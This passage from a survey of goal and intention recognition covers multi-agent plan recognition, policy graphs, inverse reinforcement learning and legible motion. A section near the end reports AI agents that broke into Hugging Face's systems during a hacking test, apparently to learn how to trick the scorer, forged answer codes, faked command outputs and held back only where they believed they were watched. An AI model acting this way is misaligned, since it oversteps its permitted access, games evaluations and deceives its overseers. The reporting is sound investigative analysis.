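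*WoRD* (2026), which introduces a recognizer of the same name, tests the problem directly by removing the true goal from the list in 200 simulated episodes, leaving one real alternative and two places that the agent was not heading for. WoRD put less confidence in its top choice than the other recognizers did, so design can make the error less severe. However, lengthening the list with six irrelevant goals lowered WoRD's accuracy by 18 percentage points and its peak confidence by 31.

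The field usually defines its task with a closed list of candidate goals. Nageris and colleagues require the candidate goals to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, and Elhadad and colleagues name the closed list as a limitation of GRAIL. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) applies language models to the task and still defines the true goal as a member of a finite list. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, allow the list to change over time, which helps when new goals become known. In their comparison, only GRAQL and the basic version of DRACO can't practically adapt to new goals. But each list is still given before the actions that the recognizer has to explain, and the recognizer must choose its answer from that list.

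### Who is working with whom

When there are several agents, the observer may also have to work out which ones are cooperating. Two drones flying toward neighboring buildings could be surveying the area together, carrying out unrelated tasks or coordinating an attack. On MMM2 the whole army shares one reward, but an analyst might still ask whether three Marines on the left are working together as a subgroup.

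*Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023) reviews two families of methods. One matches the recorded actions against a library of known team plans, and the other uses a planner to generate plans that fit those actions. Some methods can recognize a team that splits into smaller groups partway through a task. Of the seven approaches reviewed, only one works while the team is still acting, and two require a complete record of everyone's actions.

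Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2021), in *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, also group agents, but without a library. They compare each agent's actions with the usual routes to a set of landmarks, then sort the agents with k-means. They describe each group as sharing a common intention, but the groups are clusters and have the usual problems of clusters, including that the analyst chooses how many there are. Two agents that independently walk toward the same doorway would share an "intention" in this sense without cooperating.

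In *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010) showed why the combined problem is difficult. They represent the recording as a grid with one column per agent and one row per time step, and a team plan as a smaller grid of actions. The task is to find the highest-value selection of plans from the library that together account for every recorded action exactly once. In their four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 cooperate for one step, then agent 4 joins them for the remaining three, while agent 3 works alone throughout.

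They proved that this task is NP-complete. Checking a proposed explanation is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof converts exact cover, an older puzzle about choosing sets that don't overlap, into a recognition problem. The task becomes easy with a single agent and a library that spells out every plan in full, because the recording is then one string to cut into pieces.

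Later work by Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer shows when multi-agent plan recognition becomes hard. *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2015) shows that the problem is tractable for any fixed number of agents but NP-complete when the number can grow, even if the recording has only one time step. *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2011) gives efficient methods for fixed teams of at most two agents and shows that the problem is NP-complete when agents can change teams. A trained StarCraft army whose members form and dissolve small groups during a battle is closer to the NP-complete case.

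### MAGR-BB: scoring teams and goals together

*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a learned policy instead of a plan library. Its method, MAGR-BB, searches for the best complete hypothesis, which assigns every agent to a team and every team to a goal.

Their test is a version of Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which agents stack blocks into towers. Four agents form two hidden teams of two, and each team has its own workspace with seven blocks. A goal is an ordered stack of two, three or four blocks, which makes 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible goals per team. There are three ways to pair up four agents and two ways to assign the pairs to workspaces, so the number of hypotheses at every step is

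6 × 1,092 × 1,092 = 7,154,784

GRAQL would need a separate table for each goal. Thomas and colleagues instead train one network whose inputs include the acting agent's teammates and goal. During training, the network receives the agent's actual teammates and goal. During recognition, the recognizer keeps the recorded situation and actions fixed and inputs the hypothesized teammates and goal.

Suppose agent 1 clears block b while agent 2 picks up block a. To score the hypothesis that these two are building a tower with a on b, the recognizer gives the network that team, that goal and agent 1's action, and reads off the probability of what agent 2 did. It then repeats the query for the hypothesis that agent 2's partner is agent 3. The score of a hypothesis h is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all agents i and all steps τ so far:

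S(h) = Σ_τ Σ_i log max( π(a_i | o_i(h), c_i(h)), ε )

Here o_i(h) is the network's input under the hypothesis, and c_i(h) records what earlier-moving teammates did in the same step. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, as in the Marine example. Because the constant ε is set to 10⁻¹⁰, an action that the hypothesis makes impossible lowers the score by about 23 points instead of infinitely many. A team's score drops by another two points if its supposed goal is unmet when the episode finishes.

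Each team's part of the score depends only on its own members and goal, so the recognizer can score the teams separately and add the results. This also gives an upper bound for each division into teams, or partition P:

U(P) = Σ_k max_g S(T_k, g)

This is the total if each team T_k has its best-fitting goal, and no hypothesis with that partition can score higher. In this invented example, the tenth-best complete hypothesis found so far has a score of −14:

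| Partition | Best score, first team | Best score, second team | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2, agents 3 and 4 | −4 | −5 | −9 |
| Agents 1 and 3, agents 2 and 4 | −20 | −11 | −31 |

No hypothesis in the second partition can score above −31, so MAGR-BB can drop all 1.2 million of that partition's goal combinations without building any of them. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so scores never rise as more actions arrive. The bound of −31 therefore still holds at the next step, and MAGR-BB may not need to rescore that partition. Within a partition that survives, MAGR-BB starts with each team's best goal and works down the two lists until no remaining combination can enter the top ten.

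At the final step, MAGR-BB built 10 complete hypotheses, while the exhaustive search built all 7,154,784. MAGR-BB ran only 2.43 to 2.91 times faster overall, because most of the remaining work is updating a table of separate team scores that both searches use. The table has 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 entries per step. Pruning cut the updates to it by about half, and by 39% when the actions were noisiest.

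### Finding the best score and finding the right goal

Thomas and colleagues report that MAGR-BB agreed with the exhaustive search on the top hypothesis at every step and on the final top ten. Their proof guarantees this agreement, apart from ties, so the result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. If the network assigned misleading probabilities, both searches would return the same wrong answer.

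The second is that the final answer was correct. In every recording, at all four noise levels, MAGR-BB ended with the right teams and the right goals. It took much longer to find the goals than the teams:

| Share of steps disturbed | Teams correct from step | Teams and goals correct from step | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 5% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

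The goals became clear when the towers were nearly finished, by which time a person could have recognized them by looking at the table. The teams were probably easy to identify because teammates share a workspace, so seeing who touches which blocks mostly reveals who is on which team. This clue is not available for a team that shares one battlefield.

Each noise level also had only five recordings. A recognizer that is right 70% of the time would get all five right about one time in six. Thomas and colleagues call the sample small and don't present the result as a broad benchmark claim. The benchmark also doesn't include the hard cases Banerjee and colleagues identified, since it has a fixed number of agents in fixed teams of two.

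An earlier planner-based method, *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)*, also used a multi-agent blocks world and pruned its hypotheses. With its more aggressive pruning, it generated 1.05 plans per goal and time step on average for teams, compared with 0.56 for single agents. MAGR-BB does no planning during recognition, but all its output depends on a network trained beforehand.

### What an explanation takes over from the recognizer

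An analyst who writes "these two Marines are working together to draw the enemy away" based on such a score also accepts the recognizer's assumptions. One assumption is that the right answer is on the closed list, which for teams covers the possible groupings as well as the goals. MAGR-BB's list contains only pairs, so it would classify three agents working together and a fourth working alone as two pairs.

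MAGR-BB also assumes that the observer has the full state of the world and everyone's actions. This is less of a restriction when analyzing game recordings, which contain both, but giving the scoring policy the whole map can cause a different error. A Marine that walks past a wounded teammate outside its sight range may look as if it has chosen not to help. To avoid this, the scoring policy should receive only what the Marine could see.

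Every one of these methods also needs the observed agent to behave somewhat like the policy or planner that represents its goal. Nageris and colleagues state the requirement in a mild form: the policy for the true goal need not match the agent, but it must be closer to the agent's behavior than the policies for the other goals. How hard a test each study set depends on whose behavior its recognizer had to explain:

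| Method | Source of the observed behavior |
|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recognizer | Optimal and suboptimal plans |
| GRAQL | Plans from a planner, some with inserted detours |
| DRACO | Policies trained with a different algorithm from the recognizer's |
| GRAIL | Hand-scripted grid paths and a trained robot-arm policy, with and without noise |
| MAGR-BB | Replayed runs with some random actions |

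None of these studies observed people, although people's habits are GRAIL's main motivation. DRACO's test most resembles the task of explaining a trained team, because the observed policies were trained separately. Thomas and colleagues don't mention a separate policy that produced MAGR-BB's replayed runs. If the scoring network produced those runs, the recognizer was tested on behavior it already modeled almost perfectly.

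Inferring goals would be harder for a team trained with QMIX. Its networks have no input for a goal, so an analyst can't use them to predict how the team would act under a different goal and has to train separate scoring policies. Those policies may learn different conventions from the team's. In the two-region game that Omidshafiei and colleagues studied, for example, a recognizer trained on a run in which an agent goes to region A could mistake going to region B for a different goal. Repeating the recognition with scoring policies trained from several seeds would show how much the inferred goal depends on the conventions those policies learned.

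MAGR-BB's additive score also relies on the assumption that each team's actions can be judged without considering the other teams' goals. This causes no problems when the teams have separate workspaces. But on a map with a narrow passage, one group of Marines may stand still to let another group through. Waiting would have a low probability under the first group's real goal, because the score doesn't take the second group's goal into account when evaluating the first group's actions, and "hold this position" might score higher. Thomas and colleagues list shared resources among the things to test in future work.

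A recognizer will also return a goal for an agent that isn't pursuing any goal on the list, or perhaps any goal at all. The Medivac that Ellis and colleagues trained had no view of the battle, but a recognizer given the candidates "heal the most injured" and "heal the nearest" would still rank them, and it might strongly favor the first.

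## Judging whether an agent has the intention an observer sees

A goal recognizer returns a goal whether or not the agent has one, and people do much the same. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a box. All but one of the first group described the shapes as living beings, usually people.

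A second group of 36 students had to describe the shapes' personalities. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, 35 of them thought the large triangle was mean, and they used words such as "bully" and "villain". They agreed less about the small triangle, which 47% called heroic or brave and 36% called sly or clever, according to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*. The circle seemed timid to 75% of them, and 61% described it as female.

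The 35 matching answers out of 36 are not evidence that the triangle had a temper, because triangles don't have tempers. The students agreed about a pattern of movement and used the same vocabulary for it, and they had been asked to look for a personality. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes newer animations that convey rich stories, not only about fights, in just 13 to 23 seconds. We should therefore expect people who watch the front Marine on MMM2 to see it protecting the second Marine, whatever produced the movement. To support the word "protecting", an observer needs evidence beyond how the movement looks.

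### Turning a hunch into a number

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) accept that observers will guess at an agent's intentions, and in *Intention-aware policy graphs* they give observers a way to check those guesses. Their method needs only recordings of the agent's actions and surroundings, not its network or reward.

1. The observer chooses predicates, which are simple statements such as "the agent is holding soup" or "the pot is empty". Each combination of true and false predicates is one state.
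2. The observer counts how often each action and each next state follow each state. These frequencies form the policy graph, with states as points and transitions as arrows.
3. The observer proposes a desire, which consists of a set of states and an action to take there. "Serve soup" means using the "interact" action while holding soup in front of the service counter.
4. A program computes, for every state, the probability that the agent will go on to fulfill the desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this probability the intention.
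5. The observer sets a commitment threshold C and attributes the intention only in states where the probability reaches C.

For a desire d and a state s, the intention is

I_d(s) = Σ_p P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum covers every path p that leads from s to a state where the agent can fulfill the desire. P(p) is the probability of following that path, and the last factor is the probability of taking the desired action a_d at the end of it.

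Suppose an observer has 100 short recordings of a cook that starts out waiting with empty hands. In 50 of them the cook picks up a plate. In 40 of those it fills the plate with soup at the service counter, and in 36 of those it serves the soup. The other recordings stop at whichever stage the cook had reached. If each stage lasts one step, the intentions are:

| State | Steps recorded | Intention to serve |
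|---|---|---|
| Holding soup | 40 | 36 / 40 = 0.90 |
| Holding a plate | 50 | 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Waiting | 100 | 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 |

The threshold determines how much of the cook's behavior the observer can explain, and how often the explanation will be wrong. Interpretability is the share of time for which the observer can attribute some intention to the agent. Reliability is the average probability, over that time, that the agent will fulfill the attributed intention.

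| Threshold C | States with an attributed intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Holding soup | 40 / 190 = 21% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | Holding soup or a plate | 90 / 190 = 47% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | All three | 100% | 0.57 |

A low threshold lets the observer explain every step, but almost half the time the cook doesn't carry out the intention the observer attributes to it. Raising the threshold makes the observer usually right but leaves most of the recording unexplained.

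Reliability in this sense cannot fall below the threshold, because it is an average of numbers at or above the threshold. It is also calculated from the same counts as the graph. An observer who wants to know how often attributed intentions come true should therefore count them in new recordings.

The formula also has no time limit. A cook that serves soup repeatedly will almost certainly serve some eventually from any state, which would push its intention value toward 1 in every state. The program avoids this by ignoring contributions below a small cut-off, usually 0.0001. How soon an agent must act for the action to count as intended therefore depends partly on this cut-off.

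### What, how and why

An observer can use the finished graph to answer three questions. For "What does the agent intend to do now?", the program returns every desire whose intention reaches the threshold. For "How will it do that?", the program returns a path, found by repeatedly moving to the next state with the highest intention. For "Why this action?", the program compares the intention before the action with the average intention after it. If the action raises the intention, the program gives the desire as the reason.

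Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give an example from the cooking game Overcooked, in which an agent stands at a pot of finished soup with a dish in its hands. The answer to "what" the agent intends to do is serve soup, with an intention value of 0.82. The answer to "how" is that it will take the soup, move right, move down and interact with the counter, as the value rises to 0.89 and then 1.0. The answer to "why" it would take the soup is that doing so will very probably raise its intention to serve, by an expected 0.01.

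Taking soup from the pot raises the intention by only 0.01 because the intention in a state already averages over what the agent usually does there. If the agent nearly always takes the soup, taking it can hardly raise the average. In the invented example, taking the soup raises the intention from 0.72 to 0.90 only because the cook fails to take it a fifth of the time. The "why" score is therefore smallest for an agent's most dependable actions, so it doesn't measure how important an action is.

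The method cannot explain why an agent didn't do something else. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the graph contains only what happened, but such an explanation requires a causal model of what would have happened otherwise.

### What the method found in the kitchen

They built graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each, for pairs of agents in five kitchens. The candidate desires were to serve soup, to start filling an empty pot with onions, and to add onions to a pot that already had some. At a threshold of 0.5, the results varied greatly between agents:

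- In a kitchen that separates the two agents, the one with access to the pots had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%.
- Its partner could reach only the ingredients and had to pass them over a counter. It had no attributed intention at all, because nobody had listed "pass an onion" as a desire.
- In a cramped kitchen with one pot, the agents that specialized in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. They seemed idle for most of the rest.
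- An agent that chose its actions at random also scored high on reliability, but in the cramped kitchen it was in states with an attributed intention less than 0.1% of the time.

This method attributes intentions based on how likely an outcome is, even if the agent isn't aiming at it, so "intention" here is far from the everyday word. For example, if the random agent happens to be holding soup beside the counter, its random moves will probably serve the soup before long, so the method attributes to it an intention to serve. Reporting interpretability next to reliability exposes this particular case, because the random agent so rarely reaches that position.

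The method also revealed a failure that was not visible in the score. One pair earned about 102 points in a kitchen where either agent could have done the whole job alone, but one of them never reached a state in which it could fulfill any of the listed desires. Its partner, which imitated human players, did all the work.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also use the gaps in an explanation to look for missing desires. In one run, an agent had no attributed intention between steps 200 and 280. Both pots were full and it needed a plate, which its partner wasn't passing. From step 300 the agent held soup but, instead of serving it, kept turning to an onion on the counter. They suggest that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear because plates couldn't get across otherwise. This new attribution is still untested. An experimenter could do further runs, placing an onion on the counter in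 some and a plate or nothing in others, and compare what the agent does.

### What the observer puts in

The observer chooses both the predicates and the desires, and either choice can determine whether the agent appears to have an intention. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues show the effect of predicates with an agent at a traffic light that always goes up on green and always goes left on yellow. The light is yellow 50% of the time and green 5%. If the only predicate is "the light is red", green and yellow are the same state, "not red", and the agent goes up in that state only 5 times out of 55, or 9%. In the graph, the agent would appear to have little interest in going up on green, although it always does.

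The observer also chooses the desires. Adding more of them raises interpretability, but an observer who listed every action as a desire could attribute an intention at nearly every step without explaining anything. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues count the need for desires supplied by an observer as a limitation, but they also give a reason for it. Observers understand the desires they propose, whereas if a program discovered desires from statistics, someone would still have to work out why an agent would want those things.

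On MMM2, an observer who defined "protect" as standing between the second Marine and the nearest enemy could find a high probability that a front Marine intended to protect when it was only moving into firing range.

### Many goals, one behavior

More recordings do not remove this ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward from its behavior. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that if the reward is zero everywhere, every behavior is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with anything an agent does. Many other rewards will usually fit as well.

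Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), and the problem gets worse. Behavior then depends on a goal and on a decision rule that turns the goal into actions, and an observer sees only the combined result. All of the following pairs make the front Marine advance:

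| Goal | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| Keep the second Marine alive | Choose the best action for the goal |
| Get the second Marine killed | Choose the worst action for the goal |
| Advance, for its own sake | Choose the best action for the goal |
| None | Always advance at the start of a battle |

The first two pairs predict the same behavior in every possible situation, because reversing both the goal and the rule leaves the behavior unchanged. The last two can be extended to match any behavior, by rewarding the agent for whatever it does or by writing its whole behavior into the rule. Even a complete record of what the Marine would do in every situation would not show which pair is correct.

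Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't reject the strange pairs for being complicated. Any pair that fits the agent's behavior has to contain a description of that behavior in some form, and a goal such as "do whatever this agent does" needs little more than that description. The strange pairs are therefore about as simple as the simplest pair that fits, and the sensible explanation may well be longer.

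The proof shows that an observer can't infer goals from behavior without further assumptions. People who study trained teams have such assumptions, some of them well supported. Training changes the Marines' networks to raise the team's reward, so a decision rule that seeks the worst outcome is implausible. An observer can also consider only a few goals that someone stated before seeing the recording, as goal recognition does, though the right one may be missing.

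New situations help an observer distinguish between the remaining goals. If the front Marine still advances when the second Marine is missing, its behavior matches the prediction from "get into range" but not the one from "protect the second Marine". An observer can always keep the second goal by changing the decision rule, for example by adding that the Marine advances from habit, but with each such change the goal explains less of the behavior.

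An experimenter can go further and change the one thing that the supposed goal is about.

### Intention as the reason for an action

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base their definition of intention on the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would have been just as good for the agent if that action had been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

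In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would burn.

The definition also covers the steps toward a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were certain to arrive. The definition can also handle several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and none of these benefits alone would be enough for her. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that is sufficient when all are guaranteed but not when any is left out, which in Alice's case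 excludes getting the charity's newsletter.

For the front Marine, the alternative to advancing is staying back. Suppose advancing is worth 10 to the agent and staying back is worth 4. These invented values show what three different Marines would make of staying back under various guarantees:

| Guaranteed even if the Marine stays back | Marine 1 | Marine 2 | Marine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
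| The second Marine survives | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| The front Marine can hit the enemy | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Marine 1 intends to protect its teammate, Marine 2 intends to get into range, and Marine 3 intends to do both. All three advance in an ordinary battle, so an observer watching the recordings could not tell which marine had which intention.

The same test clarifies some descriptions of decoys. On the corridor map, a Zealot draws most of the enemies away and dies. If it would have stayed with its team had the enemies been certain to leave anyway, it intended to draw them away. Its death resembles Alice's car, so "sacrifices itself" is misleading unless dying is part of what makes the action worthwhile.

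What an agent intends also depends on what it believes. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Likewise, a Marine that has never seen its teammate may save that teammate's life by advancing, but it can hardly intend to.

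The definition is hard to apply to a trained team because it depends on what is good for the agent given its beliefs, which its QMIX scores don't measure. Ward and colleagues offer a second version that uses only the agent's behavior. An experimenter changes the environment so that the outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it also behaves optimally after such changes.

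Trained agents often fail to adapt to situations they didn't encounter in training. If an experimenter makes the second Marine invulnerable and the front Marine still advances, there are at least two explanations. The front Marine may never have been protecting anyone, or it may have been, but the network can't take advantage of an invulnerable teammate because training never included one. To separate these, the experimenter could train the agents for a while with the invulnerable teammate and see whether the advance disappears. That would test what purpose the advance serves under this reward, which may be as close as anyone can get to the Marine's reasons.

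The definition also covers a single decision by one agent, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. Applying it to a team requires holding the teammates' behavior fixed, so the claim becomes that the front Marine protects the second *given* how the other eight agents behave.

### When prediction is enough

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and earlier work, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses knowledge of what the thing was built to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this works reliably across many kinds of cases, the thing has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. He therefore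 considers it misguided to demand a hidden fact behind an intention.

In one of his examples, the designer of a chess program criticizes a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. No line of the rival program contains that instruction. The remark is still true and useful, because believing it helps an opponent play better. By the same reasoning, it can be true that the front Marine is trying to protect the second, even though nothing in its network stands for "protect the second Marine". We usually say what people are trying to do without inspecting their brains, too.

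This view is useful for explaining a team. "The Zealot is drawing the enemies away" is shorter than a list of network weights and, unlike the list, lets a reader predict that the Zealot will keep running when the enemies follow.

But Dennett's standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because the intentional description has to predict behavior across many situations and add something that simpler descriptions don't. "The Medivac heals the most injured" might predict most of what happens on MMM2, even for the Medivac that Ellis and colleagues trained to act on little more than the clock. It would fail as soon as someone changed which Marine was hurt. Until someone makes that change, the healing description and the clock description predict equally well, and the intentional stance gives no reason to prefer the healing one. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires a claim about what the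 agent would do if its supposed goal were already met, and predictive success in ordinary battles doesn't justify that claim.

MacDermott and colleagues turn prediction into a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). For a proposed goal, they consider agents that achieve it to a given degree and are otherwise as random as possible. These are called maximum entropy policies. A setting β determines how strongly such a policy favors better actions:

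P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for the goal)

At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more often. The method finds the β that best predicts the real agent's actions. The score is how much better this prediction is than one that treats all actions as equally likely.

Suppose the front Marine can either advance or stay, and its teammate is hurt in half of all cases. The goal "protect" makes advancing worth 1 when the teammate is hurt and gives no preference otherwise. The goal "get into range" makes advancing worth 1 in both cases. Here are the scores for two invented Marines, measured with natural logarithms, so that a perfect prediction would score 0.69:

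| Marine's behavior | "Protect" | "Get into range" |
|---|---|---|
| Advances 90% of the time in both cases | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Advances 90% of the time if the teammate is hurt, 50% if not | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Both Marines get the same score for "protect", but it is the better explanation only for the second. The first advances regardless of its teammate's health, so "get into range" describes it better. A score for one goal therefore means little until the observer has computed the scores for competing goals.

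When nobody knows the agent's goal, the method can also search for the one that gives the highest score. If the search may use any goal, it can again arrive at "do whatever this agent does", which predicts perfectly. The observer therefore has to limit what the goal may refer to, for example by allowing the health of teammates but not the Marine's own moves.

Unlike Ward and colleagues' definition, this measure doesn't need a causal model of the environment. The published algorithms are for problems with a single agent that sees the whole state, so testing a claim about a Marine with a limited view and nine teammates would require a version that predicts the Marine's actions from what it could see. The test would also require battles in which the rival goals favor different actions, because goals that always favor the same action get the same score.

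### Reading motives from hundreds of agents

Another kind of evidence is the chain of thought, the text that language-model agents usually write while working toward an action. An investigator can search it for reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's account that the purpose was to steal solutions to the test.

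METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with an investigator from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought. About 700 agents had joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to the investigators to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

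The figures come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI agents working for the investigators read these transcripts and tagged every reason for joining that they detected:

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
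| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so the claim about the main motive also depends on judging which reason came first for each agent. The analysis put the scorer first for about 60% and solutions or records first for about 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent may want other agents' records to learn about the scorer.

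The agents' situation supports the finding independently of the tags. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. An observer who knew this but saw only the agents' actions might have found their efforts pointless. As in the case of Louis, the efforts make sense only given what the agents believed.

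METR's investigators were fairly open about their uncertainty. They had no time to check the tags in detail. They relied on AI agents that made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of this work, was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, published a short summary under the same title. It gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason and leaves out the warning about the tags.

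Chains of thought can also mislead, because an agent may write a reason that doesn't affect what it does, or act on one it never writes down. METR also found faked command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it saw were small tests, though, and the agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning. Many agents gave no clear account of how the attack would help them, and wrote of a general hope of finding something useful.

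An experiment inspired by Ward and colleagues' definition would rerun the agents, giving some the scorer's code at the start and others the solutions. If the first group no longer attempted the attack but the second still did, the finding about the scorer would have much stronger support. The investigators couldn't run such an experiment on the model behind about 95% of the attackers because OpenAI had deactivated it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* raised the lack of such experiments as one of several objections.

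One agent's history is close to a natural version of the test. It had coordinated much of the earlier cheating and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When the agents it had sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as we would expect if the connection had been its reason for taking part. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR notes that it may have run out of budget.

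## Having agents announce their intentions

Designers can make an observer's work easier by having agents show what they are about to do. An agent can signal its intention through its movements, a learned message to its teammates, or ordinary language. The observer then has to check whether the signal matches what the agent does next, and whether any teammate acts on it.

### Movement that reveals the goal

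Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The legibility of a path ξ, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates the formula, is

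Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(g* | ξ_0→t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

P(g* | ξ_0→t) is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal g* after watching the movement until time t. The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, so a path scores well if the observer soon becomes nearly sure of the true goal.

To compute that probability, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect efficient movement and that a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost. Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) and heads for the right-hand one of two targets, at (−2, 8) and (2, 8). Cost is distance, and the observer initially considers both targets equally likely. If we count only the shortest way to finish each path, the probability of a target is proportional to exp(−distance still to go):

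| Checkpoint | Straight path | Probability of right target | Curved path | Probability of right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 2) | 0.58 | (2, 2) | 0.77 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 0.71 | (3, 4) | 0.91 |
| 3 | (1.5, 6) | 0.88 | (3, 6) | 0.96 |

If the three checkpoints have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 0.67 for legibility and the curved path scores 0.85. But the curved path is 13% longer, and its predictability score, which Dragan and Srinivasa define as exp(−cost), is about a third of the straight path's.

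*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how far a robot's path can stray from the one people expect, because too much exaggeration makes the robot's goal less clear. In the paper's user studies, legibility rose within that limit. Beyond it, the movement confused people, and they became less confident that they knew the goal.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested detours that make a robot's goal clear in a physical task shared with a person. The results suggest that they improved performance and made the collaboration more fluent. The thesis also extends the method to deception, where the robot moves in a way that makes a wrong goal look likely.

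*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) cites later methods that learn legibility with reinforcement learning or inverse reinforcement learning instead of using hand-written cost functions, and *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) cites extensions of legibility to multi-robot systems. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) describes a method for multi-agent collision avoidance that uses the agents' angular momentum to signal how they intend to pass one another.

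Trained agents can also be rewarded directly for how much their actions reveal about their goals. Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe work by Strouse and colleagues in which only some agents know the goal. In cooperative tasks, training raises the mutual information between an informed agent's goal and its actions, which makes the goal easier to infer. In competitive tasks, training lowers the mutual information, so the agent learns to hide its goal.

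QMIX gives the front Marine on MMM2 no incentive to make its intentions clear. A Marine trained to do so might first step sideways into the line of fire, which would show that it was protecting the second Marine rather than getting into range, but the team could lose a shot as a result.

### Learned messages about the future

In many teams that learn to communicate, a message condenses what the sender sees and has seen. Kim and colleagues wanted agents to share what they were going to do. In their method, each agent composes a message as follows:

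1. It predicts its teammates' current actions from its own observation.
2. It uses that prediction and its own action to predict its next observation.
3. Its policy chooses an action for the imagined observation. The agent repeats the process until it has an imagined trajectory, usually five steps long including the present one.
4. An attention mechanism weights the steps and compresses them into a message m of three or five numbers:

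m = Σ_h α_h v_h

Here v_h is a short summary of step h. The weights α_h add up to 1 and depend partly on the messages the agent has just received. Training uses corrections from every agent's policy to adjust the part that composes the message, so the message comes to contain information that helps the team act well.

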